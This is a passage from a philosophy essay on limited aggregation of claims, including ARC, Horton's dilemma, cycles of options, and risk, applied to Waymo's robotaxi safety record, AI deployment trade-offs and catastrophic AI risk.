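Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes figures comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have been in about 1,020 crashes causing injury over that distance, while its cars were in about 180, 82 per cent fewer. For crashes causing death or serious injury, the numbers were about 58 expected for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars.

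Both sides of this comparison include similar kinds of injuries, some slight and some severe. ARC and full aggregation therefore both favour the robotaxis, even without counting the riders' convenience. The cars were in 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions with injuries. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo concedes that its cars have not driven far enough for a comparison of deaths alone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also urges caution because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its record may come from cars unlike those now on the road (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

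A better design would reduce the remaining injuries, but people get hurt while a city waits for one. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company then suspended driverless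 freeway rides nationwide. It says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing.

Waymo issued a recall over closed lanes but was still working on the remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). A second recall concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. Together, the recalls affected all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

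A robotaxi that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill him, while a rider who has to take city streets may lose twenty minutes. If those were the only claims, no number of delayed riders could justify keeping robotaxis on the freeway. But if robotaxis are banned from the freeway, some riders will take it with a human driver instead. If robotaxis turn out to be as much safer than human drivers there as they are in the city, the ban will leave some of those riders seriously injured, and their claims also count.

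Software that reliably recognised road closures would remove the conflict between riders and road workers. But Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company made corrections following similar incidents in May, so regulators have good reason to ask for proof that the next correction works.

### Money, inspectors and attention

Money spent on one cause is unavailable for another within the same budget. A foundation that gives its last million dollars to research on AI systems that escape human control cannot also use it to help people appeal against false fraud findings. Across society, however, budgets are often separate, and a donor who gives because she fears extinction might never have given to the people accused of fraud. Waymo makes a similar point about road safety. In response to the suggestion that society should concentrate on existing solutions instead, it says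 that the industry is largely privately funded, so supporting robotaxis need not take anything from other improvements. That is a fair point about investors' money, but public officials still have to supervise the cars.

Those officials' time is harder to share, because staff on one inquiry cannot spend the same hour on another. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator was handling the two Waymo recalls and an inquiry into robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it. Claims Journal reports that the regulator and federal crash investigators were also examining a January case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. But some of the officials' work helps with several harms at once. If companies had to report serious failures and admit outside testers, officials could learn from the same reports about biased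 benefit decisions and about models that evade their safeguards.

Experiments can partly test whether public attention is scarce in this way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the much greater concern.

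This is good evidence that one worry does not displace the other, at least shortly after people read a headline. But the experiments did not measure what legislators or editors do, and a parliament may have time for only one bill even if people worry about both problems. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

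An essay in the magazine Undark argues that people who profit from AI sacrifice far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms and costs of their products now. If a company uses talk of extinction to put off fixing its products, its shareholders gain and its users lose, while the possible victims of a future catastrophe gain nothing from the delay.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger usually supports concern about others. For example, if a company releases a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, strangers may use it to make sexual deepfakes of a woman they know, and someone else may use it to plan an attack. The woman and the people the attack would kill all have an interest in safeguards that are harder to remove. But some protective measures would conflict with the interests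 of other people with present-day claims. Preventing downloads of the model would limit how thoroughly researchers can check it for racial bias, and identity checks on every user would make an attack harder but could expose a dissident to her government. In these cases ARC can be used to compare the competing claims, and the dissident's may be as grave as anyone's.

### When the firm causes the grave harm

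Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, describes ARC as an attempt to match intuitions about duties in rescue cases. A rescuer responds to a danger that something else caused, whereas an AI company's own product may be the cause.

Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. A lifeboat captain may leave one swimmer to drown in order to reach five others, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five people. ARC as stated does not distinguish killing from failing to save, because it measures only what each person stands to lose. Suppose a software update would prevent eleven wrongful detentions but also make one of the government department's driverless vans run over a pedestrian who would otherwise have been safe. On the invented scale, the detentions still outweigh the death by 1,100 to 1,000, so ARC favours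 the update, although hardly anyone would think the department may install it.

The department could give extra weight to harms that it causes. If a death it causes counts double, at 2,000, the relevance threshold, which is 0.05 of that weight, rises from 50 to 100. A detention, at 100, just meets the threshold, and it takes 21 detentions to outweigh the death. If the death counts triple, the threshold is 150 and no number of detentions can outweigh it. Even a modest multiplier can therefore raise the number of lesser claims needed to outweigh a grave one, or exclude them altogether.

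The reasoning behind the Sacrifice Test supports the same conclusion. A woman may keep her legs rather than save a stranger's life, but she may not push a stranger under a van to keep them. If we asked which losses a person may avoid by *killing* a stranger, almost no loss short of death would qualify, and perhaps not even death. So someone who accepts Voorhoeve's argument for adding up middling claims in a rescue has no similar argument for adding them up to justify killing someone.

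How far this applies depends on what the product does. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, as some families allege has happened, the company is much closer to causing his death than if the chatbot missed signs that his friends also missed. A company whose model helps somebody make a biological weapon falls between those cases, since the attacker makes the final choice but may have been unable to act without the model.

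A robotaxi that runs someone over clearly causes harm, but taking all robotaxis off the road would leave human drivers to injure more people. Robotaxis are easy to justify to most pedestrians, because the same cars that might hit them also make them safer overall. They are harder to justify to a man who repairs freeways at night if they make his work more dangerous. He may be a little safer when he crosses a city street, and that benefit counts for him as it does for other pedestrians. But the hundreds of injuries that Waymo estimates its cars have prevented to other people do not reduce his own risk.

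A lifeboat captain cannot stop the storm, but a firm that causes the danger can also remove it. The operator of the AI assistant can switch off its medication advice until the engineers have corrected it, which lets them spend the night on the display error. The dying user's claim then competes with the claims of people who want medication advice before morning, rather than with the millions of headaches. Most of these people can ring a pharmacist, but if some cannot, and would come to serious harm without the advice, the operator still has a hard choice.

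## Mixed groups, chains of cases and the consistency objections

Few AI policies help only one kind of person, and ARC is hard to apply to mixed groups. Its fourth clause compares each claim with the "strongest competing claim". Tomlin points out that this could mean either the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest claim that anyone has, including people on the claimant's own side. He calls this choice the anchoring problem. Philosophers had not needed to choose before because both meanings gave the same answer in the examples they were using.

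### Two readings of one clause

On the invented scale, a death is set at 1,000, a detention at 100 and stopped benefits at 20. With *k* at 0.05, stopped benefits count against a detention but not against a death.

Suppose first that a government department compares claims across sides when choosing between two software updates. The first update would prevent a death and the second would prevent 11 detentions, so the second wins by 1,100 to 1,000. The engineers then discover that the first update would also restore benefits to six people, and the second to a billion. The six people's claims are compared with the detentions, so they count and add 120, but the billion people's claims are compared with the death, so they don't count. The first update now wins by 1,120 to 1,100.

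Tomlin considers this kind of result devastating. It violates what he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that claims of the same strength should have the same weight in the decision. Respect for the dying person cannot explain the result. The department was already going to let her die to prevent the 11 detentions, and defenders of limited aggregation do not think that disrespectful. It is hard to see why letting her die would become disrespectful when the same update also helps a billion more people.

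Now suppose that the department compares every claim with the strongest one on either side. One update would restore benefits to 66 people, and the other would prevent 11 detentions. The first update wins by 1,320 to 1,100. The engineers then learn that it would also save someone's life. The death raises the threshold to 50, so the stopped benefits no longer count, and the first update loses by 1,000 to 1,100. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew in the same position. They are heading for a large group of people and speed up when they hear that somebody in the group is dying, but their ethics adviser tells them to turn around. This reversal violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving when the alternative stays the same.

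He also tries two more complicated rules that begin by comparing claims across sides. One then excludes all claims of a given strength if any of them fails the comparison, while the other includes every claim at least as strong as one that passes. The table gives his counterexamples to all four rules, converted to the invented scale.

| Rule for relevance | Before the addition | Addition | After the addition |
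|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the other side | 11 detentions beat 1 death | 6 stopped benefits to the death, a billion to the detentions | The death's side wins, 1,120 to 1,100 |
| Compare with both sides | 66 stopped benefits beat 11 detentions | 1 death to the 66 benefits | The benefits' side loses, 1,000 to 1,100 |
| If one claim fails, exclude its equals | 66 stopped benefits beat 11 detentions and 1 stopped benefit | 1 death to the 66 benefits | The larger benefits group loses, 1,000 to 1,100 |
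| If one claim passes, include all as strong | 1 death beats 52 stopped benefits | 1 stopped benefit to the death | The death's side loses, 1,020 to 1,040 |

Under the last rule, a person dies so that 52 others can get their benefits back, and this happens only because someone on her own side has lost benefits too. Tomlin fears that no rule of this kind can satisfy both principles. He was prepared to accept limited aggregation until he worked out these cases.

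In reply, Mann (2020) argues in *The relevance view* that the view's internal logic is sound, and she defends comparing claims across sides. A defender of that reading must either accept its verdict about the billion people or explain it away.

### Matching claims instead of excluding them

Tomlin later worked with Aart van Gils on a different repair, a form of local relevance. Van Gils (2019) describes the method in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*. It starts with the strongest claim on either side. If the other side does not have enough relevant claims to match it, the strongest claim wins. If it does, we set the matched claims aside and repeat with the strongest claim left.

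This deals with both of the cases above. When a billion people's stopped benefits are added to the detentions, ten detentions match the death and five of the six stopped benefits match the eleventh detention. That leaves one person's stopped benefits against a billion people's, so the second update wins. In the lifeboat case, ten detentions match the death, and the 66 stopped benefits easily outweigh the remaining detention.

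The method runs into trouble when claims do not match exactly. Suppose four people each face a harm of strength 300, and one person on the other side faces death, with a strength of 1,000. Three and a third of the four claims match the death, which leaves two-thirds of a claim, with a strength of 200. A claim of strength 12 is too weak to count against a full claim of 300 (the threshold is 15) but strong enough to count against the remaining 200 (the threshold is 10). Van Gils would compare the weaker claim with the remainder. But if the remainder is small enough, a sore throat could determine who lives, and he concedes that defenders may have to accept this.

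It is also unclear which claims to match first when a claim is relevant to several others. Joe Horton used a version of this problem to pose a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation.

### Horton's dilemma

Suppose the department must choose between a first update that would prevent one death and a second that would restore benefits to 66 people. It should choose the first. It then learns that the first update would also prevent 12 detentions, and the second would also prevent 11. The first update was already the better choice and the new information adds more to its side, so the department should still choose it. But suppose the department matches the death with ten of the second update's detentions, and the eleventh with one of the first update's. That leaves 11 detentions (1,100) against 66 stopped benefits (1,320), which favors the second update.

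The department can avoid this switch by first matching detentions with detentions. That leaves a death and one detention against the stopped benefits, so the first update wins. But then the result changes if the department divides the same choice into parts. The table gives ARC's verdicts, which are the same whether we compare each claim with those on the other side or with the strongest claim overall.

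| How the department divides the choice | First update | Second update | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package | 1 death, 12 detentions | 11 detentions, 66 stopped benefits | First, 2,200 to 1,100 |
| Two choices | 1 death | 11 detentions | Second, 1,100 to 1,000 |
| | 12 detentions | 66 stopped benefits | Second, 1,320 to 1,200 |
| Two choices, with different pairs | 1 death | 66 stopped benefits | First, 1,000 to 0 |
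| | 12 detentions | 11 detentions | First, 1,200 to 1,100 |

A defender of limited aggregation must therefore accept either that adding more benefit to the better of two updates than to its rival can make it the worse one, or that two parts can each lose to their counterparts but win when combined. Full aggregation avoids both problems because if each part has a larger total than its counterpart, the combined total is larger too.

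Hart answers Horton in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. He agrees that the switch would be devastating, but thinks defenders can avoid it by matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. He argues that reversals between parts and packages are unavoidable, because the same package can be made from pairs that the first update wins and from pairs that it loses. But he does not think they are absurd, because values that interact do not simply add up. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and a football team whose players are each better than their counterparts can still lose to a side that plays well together. Similarly, when the department packages the updates, people with stopped benefits who had been competing only with detainees also compete with someone who is dying.

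Horton tries to show how strange this is with two pairs of buttons, one on your left and one on your right. Each button saves a different group, and you may press one in each pair. If you can reach both pairs at once, you seem to face a single combined choice. If your arms are too short, you face two separate choices, so who lives would depend on the length of your arms. Hart replies that the number of choices depends on whether pressing a button in one pair limits what you can do with the other, not on whether you press them together. If there is no such limit, you face two choices however long your arms are, but if two buttons share a wire that can carry only one signal, you face one choice even if you press them an hour apart.

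Van Gils also thinks that Horton's argument fails, but if he had to choose between the two results, he would keep the method that starts with the strongest claim and accept the switch. Hart's choice seems better to me. Packaging two decisions together changes whose claims compete, whereas the dying person's position is no worse when her side gains 12 detentions and the other side gains 11. The drawback is that who gets help can depend on how a decision is packaged.

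### A cycle of three policies

Limited aggregation can rank options in a cycle even when everyone in each group faces the same harm. Restoring benefits to 66 people takes priority over preventing 11 detentions, and preventing 11 detentions takes priority over preventing one death. But preventing the death takes priority over restoring the benefits, because stopped benefits are too minor a harm to count against a death. So whichever policy the department chooses, one of the other two would take priority over it if they were the only options.

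This pattern violates transitivity, the requirement that if A has priority over B, and B over C, then A has priority over C. It also makes the choice between two of the policies depend on whether the third is available. If the department could choose any of the three, the death would make the stopped benefits irrelevant, and ARC would favour preventing the detentions by 1,100 to 1,000. If preventing the death were not an option, ARC would favour restoring the benefits. The department prevents the death in neither case, and many philosophers and economists think that an option you are not going to take should not affect your choice among the others. They call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

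Voorhoeve and Kamm answer that the option of saving a life matters even when we do not take it, because we owe the dying person respect. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to help people facing paraplegia instead of the dying person, but not to help people facing quadriplegia. Restoring benefits when nobody is dying is therefore a different act from restoring them while leaving someone to die. If we describe the options this way, the department has not reversed its view of the same two acts.

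Tomlin, otherwise a critic, finds these replies convincing. He adds that even utilitarians should not expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Suppose that giving some good to A would be best for other people's happiness, followed by giving it to B and then to C, but C would be miserable at losing to A in particular. A utilitarian may then have to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

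Privitera argues that Voorhoeve fails to remove the problems that come from choosing in cycles. A familiar worry is that others can exploit a person who chooses this way. Suppose the department has bought the update that prevents 11 detentions. A contractor offers, for a small fee, to swap it for the one that restores 66 people's benefits. For another fee, he offers to swap that for the one that prevents the death, and for a third, to swap that for the original update. If the department judges each offer separately, it pays all three fees and ends up where it began. An official who knew about all three updates from the start could keep the first one and pay nothing, but the offers may reach her one at a time.

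Horton has a further objection about sequences of choices. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that this objection relies on principles about choosing over time that we have other reasons to reject. One reason is that these principles conflict with the common view that people have some freedom to favour their own interests.

### Choosing among more than two options

Mann accepts that a dying person's claim can exclude weaker claims, but thinks that Voorhoeve's version excludes too much. In an example adapted from Mann, the department can prevent one death, prevent 20 detentions, or prevent 19 detentions and restore benefits to a million people. The third policy beats each of the others when only those two are available. But if the death makes stopped benefits irrelevant to the whole decision, the second policy beats the third by 2,000 to 1,900. A million people would go without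 their benefits to prevent one more detention, although the dying person gets no help either way. Mann thinks respect for her only requires that we not count the benefits against *her* claim.

Mann therefore compares the options in pairs. If no other option beats a policy, the department should choose it. If every policy loses to another, she asks how much can still be said for each one against the policy that beats it. In the cycle of three, the death keeps a strength of 1,000 against the detentions that outweigh it, and the detentions keep 1,100 against the stopped benefits. The stopped benefits keep nothing against the death. The department should therefore prevent the detentions. (If several policies beat the same one, Mann uses the comparison in which it does worst.)

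This gives the answer that most defenders of limited aggregation want, but it does not restore independence. If the department could no longer prevent the death, it would still have to switch to restoring the benefits. And because Mann compares claims across sides within each pair, her rule still implies that six people's stopped benefits can change a decision while a billion people's cannot.

Campbell Brown has a simpler repair, which Mann describes and rejects. Each of the three policies in the cycle is better than one rival and worse than another, so Brown treats all three as permissible. Under his rule, if we may choose an option, we may also choose any other that is at least as good in a direct comparison, which is an attractive kind of consistency. But the rule also allows the department to restore benefits to 66 people and let someone die, which limited aggregation was supposed to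 forbid.

Pairwise comparison has another advantage when a person could end up in more than two positions. Suppose X will die unless we let a million people have headaches, and a third option would kill X and the million. Mann scores death as 0, life with a headache as 99 and full health as 100. If we measure everyone's claim from the worst outcome available to them, saving X satisfies claims with a total strength of 99,000,100, while preventing the headaches satisfies claims totalling 100 million. All of these claims are strong enough to count, so on this measure we should let X die to prevent the headaches. If we compare the options in pairs, the third option doesn't affect the choice between saving X and preventing the headaches, and we should save X.

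### Four steps from a false label to a death

Critics can also build longer chains of cases. With *k* at 0.05, a harm is relevant to any harm up to twenty times as strong. Two harms of strength 800 outweigh a death, because together they come to 1,600. Forty-two harms of strength 40 (1,680) outweigh those two, 882 harms of strength 2 (1,764) outweigh the 42, and 18,522 false labels of strength 0.1 (1,852) outweigh the 882. Each verdict follows from ARC. If we could chain these verdicts together, 18,522 false labels would outweigh a death, even though ARC implies that no number of them can.

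A lower threshold does not help. With *k* at 1/180, the figure that Voorhoeve's lifetime limit suggested, a false label counts against a harm of strength 18 and that harm counts against a death, so the chain has only two steps.

A defender could argue that at least one link in the chain fails. But Mann notes that there must then be some harm that no number of slightly lesser, nearly indistinguishable harms can outweigh. Liao and Lim's fixed line has this consequence for any two harms just either side of it.

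The other reply is to accept every step but deny that the verdicts combine. This is easier to defend if limited aggregation is a view about whom we owe help. When we choose between people with false labels and people with slightly worse harms, nobody is dying, so neither choice can disrespect a dying person. The reply is much harder for someone like Temkin to accept, because he applies limited aggregation to the badness of outcomes. He would have to say that each outcome in the chain is worse than the one before, yet the last is better than the first.

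### Three islands in fog

A cycle can also make limited aggregation recommend something that is worse for everyone in advance. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) gives an example in which you are on a ship with a supply of medicine. Without it, the only inhabitant of island A will die, the 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and the million on island C will each lose a finger. Lost fingers are relevant to lost arms, and lost arms to a death, but lost fingers are not relevant to a death.

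You are near two of the islands, but because of fog you cannot tell which two. You can reach only one in time. The people on the farther island would have to wait longer, which would be stressful. The table shows the three equally likely possibilities.

| Closer island | Farther island | Island limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A (1 death) | B (1,000 arms) | B, the farther |
| B (1,000 arms) | C (1 million fingers) | C, the farther |
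| C (1 million fingers) | A (1 death) | A, the farther |

Wherever you are, you should head for the farther island, so it seems you should do so without waiting for the fog to lift. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island you choose, and whoever you rescue waits longer if you choose the farther one. All 1,001,001 islanders would therefore prefer you to head for the closer one.

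A full aggregationist escapes the puzzle because she thinks a million lost fingers outweigh a death. If C is closer and A is farther, she favours C, so the farther island is not always the right choice. A defender of limited aggregation must either head for the closer island, knowing that she would have chosen the other one if she could see, or do what every islander would vote against. Earlier puzzles of this kind assumed that people should accept a small risk of death to avoid a minor harm. Kowalczyk does not need that assumption, because even someone who hated risk would rather have the same chance of rescue without the delay. (Whether to measure claims before or after the fog lifts depends on how we treat risk in general.)

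### Who draws up the options

A manager who understood these results could often get the verdict she wanted without lying about the harms or changing *k*. In Horton's dilemma, if she wants to prevent the death, she can put each of the two updates to her safety board as a single package. If she would rather prevent the 11 detentions and restore the 66 people's benefits, she can ask one committee to compare the death with the 11 detentions and another to compare the 12 detentions with the stopped benefits.

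Hart's test limits this power somewhat. If the engineers can release the parts separately, the department could save the dying person and also restore the benefits. Her claim then doesn't compete with those of the people who lost benefits, and it is a mistake to use it to exclude theirs. But often the parts are tied together because of somebody's decision, such as when a company allows only one release each quarter or assigns all its testing staff to one project.

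The manager can also influence the result by adding an option that she expects to lose. Suppose the board is about to restore benefits to 66 people rather than prevent 11 detentions. If she adds a fatal fault that would take the same engineers just as long to correct, then under both Voorhoeve's rule and Mann's the board prevents the detentions instead, and the fatal fault stays uncorrected. Under Brown's rule the board may choose any of the three, so the result depends on whoever has the final say. The options can also affect the result without any bad faith, because a team that handles only benefit errors may never see the list of fatal faults, and so may decide differently from a board that sees both.

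A company that used limited aggregation would therefore need rules for drawing up its options as well as for weighing claims. It could require engineers to split each option into any parts they can release separately, and have someone other than the manager check whether grouping the parts differently would change the verdict. If it would, and only the company's own release schedule ties the parts together, the manager should have to justify that schedule to the people it makes worse off.

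## Whether a small chance of death is a minor claim

Most of the cases above treat each harm as certain, but AI decisions usually make a harm more or less likely. A robotaxi company exposes every pedestrian in a city to a slight risk of death, and a laboratory that tests its models for dangerous abilities makes many people slightly safer. To apply ARC to these decisions, we have to know whether a person with a tiny chance of dying has a claim like a dying person's or one more like that of someone with a headache.

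### Claims before and after the draw

Suppose a faulty update will kill one of a thousand users, and a random number generated during installation will determine which one. The engineers can withdraw the update or use the time to correct another fault that will put a man in jail for weeks. On the invented scale, a death has a strength of 1,000 and his detention 100. With *k* at 0.05, a claim needs a strength of 5 to count against the detention.

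An ex ante claim belongs to a particular person, and we measure it by her expected loss before anyone knows the outcome. Each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, so each has a claim of strength 1. None of these claims counts, so the engineers should keep the man out of jail. We measure an ex post claim by the harm someone would suffer in an outcome, whoever that person turns out to be. One of the users will certainly die, and whoever it is has a claim of strength 1,000, so the engineers should withdraw the update.

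A full aggregationist gets the same total both ways, because a thousand claims of strength 1 also come to 1,000. ARC gives different answers because it compares individual claims before adding any up.

Ex post claims are harder to define when the harm may not happen. Steuwer suggests ranking the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off (*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, 2021). "The worst-off user" then refers to different people in different outcomes, and we discount that user's claim by the chance that even she escapes harm.

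### One expected death in three patterns

Steuwer explores the difference with a series of cases, most of which come from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. To stop a comet that carries a deadly pathogen, a government must either cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg or impose a one-in-40-million risk of death on each of 40 million Californians. The risk takes different forms. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky kills exactly one Californian. In Guns, a separate gun points at each of them and fires at random. In Gas, which Steuwer added, a gas drifts over the state and will almost certainly do nothing, but will kill everyone if it turns toxic.

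The expected number of deaths is one in every case. The table gives Bob's leg a strength of 300, so a claim needs a strength of at least 15 to count against it.

| Case | What may happen | Ex post claims | Who has priority ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | One person certainly dies | One of 1,000 | The Californians |
| Guns | 63% chance of at least one death, 26% of at least two, 8% of at least three | 632, 264, 80, 19 and some smaller ones | The Californians |
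| Gas | One-in-40-million chance that all 40 million die | 40 million of 0.000025 each | Bob |

Any given Californian's ex ante claim is 0.000025 in every row, so on the ex ante view Bob keeps his leg in all three cases. On the ex post view he keeps it only in Gas. Steuwer counts the result in Gas against the ex post view, because people adopt that view partly to take unidentified victims as seriously as identified ones, and here it gives an expected death no weight.

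Robotaxi crashes are mostly like Guns, since one crash hardly affects the chance of another. A catastrophe in which AI kills a whole population is like Gas.

### Ten patients or AI security research

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that because such a catastrophe is all-or-nothing, people who reject full aggregation should often give low priority to preventing it. She mainly argues against longtermism, the view that we should concentrate on improving the very far future because so many people may live then. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have ordinary claims.

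In her central case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. The research would benefit a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. Arthur's donation would cut that risk to five in ten million. Multiplying the reduction by 100 million people gives 50 lives saved in expectation, 40 more than the treatment would save.

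Ex ante, each patient has a claim of nearly 1,000, while each of the 100 million has a claim of 0.0005. With *k* at 0.05, a claim would need a strength of about 50 to count. Curran does not rely on a particular threshold. She points out that nobody would suffer the sum of 100 million tiny changes in risk, just as nobody suffers the sum of many headaches, and that deciding by this sum seems disrespectful to the patients.

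She also applies the Sacrifice Test to a case she calls Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably die unless he helps. The road is fairly dangerous and he cannot see far along it, so crossing carries a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him. Most people would agree that Harry must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to someone else's large risk of death. Curran acknowledges that people may judge differently if the rescuer has to enter an abstract lottery with the same odds, but she gives more weight to how we treat risk in everyday life.

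Adopting the ex post view does not help the case for the research, because the catastrophe will kill either everyone or no one. The research will make a difference in only one case in two million, so Arthur can be almost certain that nobody will die because he treated the patients. If each person's risk were independent, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he had let them die to save more people from the same fate. As things are, each of the 100 million possible victims does have an ex post claim, but after discounting it is again 0.0005. Curran concludes that expected numbers of deaths matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen.

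### Bigger risks and earlier comparisons

One objection is that Arthur's case starts from an unusually small risk, while some catastrophes may be much more likely. Curran replies that the size of the reduction matters, not the initial risk. If the risk were 20 per cent and Arthur's donation lowered it by the same five in ten million, each person's claim would still be 0.0005. She thinks most attempts to improve the far future have similarly tiny effects because we cannot control the far future with much certainty.

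She allows some exceptions. Money left in trust might reliably help people far in the future. If the initial risk is high, the people who face it are badly off in expectation, which may add weight to their claims. Her reply also implies that the argument doesn't cover every policy on catastrophic AI. If *k* is 0.05, a measure that cut everyone's risk of death by five percentage points would give people claims that count against a certain death.

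The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk raised another objection, that we could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. Death is relevant to death, so the 100 million claims would count, and even after discounting they would total 50,000 against the patients' 10,000. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that shortens many journeys but gives the one inhabitant of a remote island a tiny chance of being hit by a falling plane. If we compared the harms before discounting, the passengers' convenience would be irrelevant to the islander's death, and the flight path would be wrong however small the risk.

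Risky Rescue, however, is hard to generalise. Suppose ten children will live only if all 100 million people in a country cross a road like Harry's, each at a one-in-two-million risk of death. If no risk that small counts against a child's life, everyone must cross, and about 50 people will die to save ten. The ex ante view cannot count these deaths, but the ex post view does, because the risks are independent and many people will almost certainly die.

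Curran does not claim to have shown that Arthur should ignore AI risk. She notes that, by her reasoning, much of what governments do to prepare for natural disasters would probably be wrong too, and that some readers will take this as evidence against limited aggregation. She suspects that no consistent theory can permit us to work on such risks and also forbid us to let a man die so that a trainload of passengers arrives on time.

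### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, defends the opposite verdict. In his example, you can protect either eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they will all die, or a hundred Texans from certain death. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, for the reasons Curran gives.

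His argument begins with a different threat to the same eight million New Yorkers. A random lottery will choose exactly 800 of them to die, and you can save either those 800 or one Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, so on the standard ex ante view you should save Ted. Francis finds it incredible that 800 people should die instead of one just because nobody yet knows which 800. In another of his cases, the same view implies that you should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives, because the trillion victims will be chosen at random from a population a million times larger.

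Francis argues that if the New Yorkers' claims count in the lottery, they must also count when the danger is a single catastrophe. Each New Yorker faces the same risk in both cases, and the only difference is how her fate is connected to her neighbours'. He assumes that the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many other people's claims the same choice would satisfy. He calls this the Individualist Restriction on Claims, and thinks anyone who appeals to the separateness of persons should accept it. Someone who dismisses a billion headaches because each is too weak by itself cannot reasonably let numbers determine which claims are relevant elsewhere. It follows that a claim to avoid even a small risk of death is relevant when weighed against a claim to avoid certain death.

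An ex post theorist can agree about the 800 and still reject the restriction. Francis therefore uses three versions of a lottery to try to show how much the theorist would give up by rejecting it.

In Fair Lottery, 99 million people must each take one of 100 million numbered tickets, and anyone whose number comes up dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds all 99 million tickets. If a broken finger is too minor to count against a nearly certain death, you should stop Unfair Lottery. On the ex post view, you should then also stop Fair Lottery, because in both there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody dies.

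In the last version, only Bill enters, with one ticket. Here it is clearly permissible to prevent the broken fingers, since we drive people with broken fingers to hospital even though the journey slightly endangers pedestrians. The claim to be spared broken fingers must therefore be relevant to Bill's claim. In Fair Lottery, the finger claim is weighed against 99 million claims exactly like Bill's. If relevance cannot depend on how many such claims there are, the finger claim is still relevant, and the ex post verdict on Fair Lottery is wrong.

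### Who holds the unidentified victim's claim

Otsuka offers a way to resist this conclusion. In Fair Lottery, an actual person will almost certainly die. On his view, we should treat that person as having a strong claim even though we cannot yet say who it is.

Francis asks who could hold this claim. Suppose it is Bill, because his number will in fact come up. He would then have an equally strong claim when he enters alone and his number comes up, but nobody thinks we have to protect him from a one-in-100-million risk if that would mean 99 million broken fingers. If his claim is strong only when others enter too, its strength depends on them, which the restriction rules out. The same argument applies to every other entrant, and nobody else could hold the claim. Francis concedes that people who still feel they must prevent the death may decide to give up the restriction. They would then need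 another explanation of what is wrong with adding up headaches.

Steuwer accepts Otsuka's argument for some unidentified victims. In another version of the comet case, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but who will die is already settled, so Steuwer gives that person an undiscounted claim. In Wheel, by contrast, nothing about any Californian determines beforehand that the ball will hit her. Steuwer calls the dust's victim "doomed" and the wheel's victim "luckless", and thinks a doomed person has more to complain about because she never had a chance of escaping.

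Steuwer illustrates this with a Second World War story, which may not be true, about bomber crews with a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the crews would have flown one-way missions with extra bombs and the other half would have stayed on the ground. Before the crews were picked, each man would have had a one-in-two chance of survival, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks it was rejected because it would have doomed half the men.

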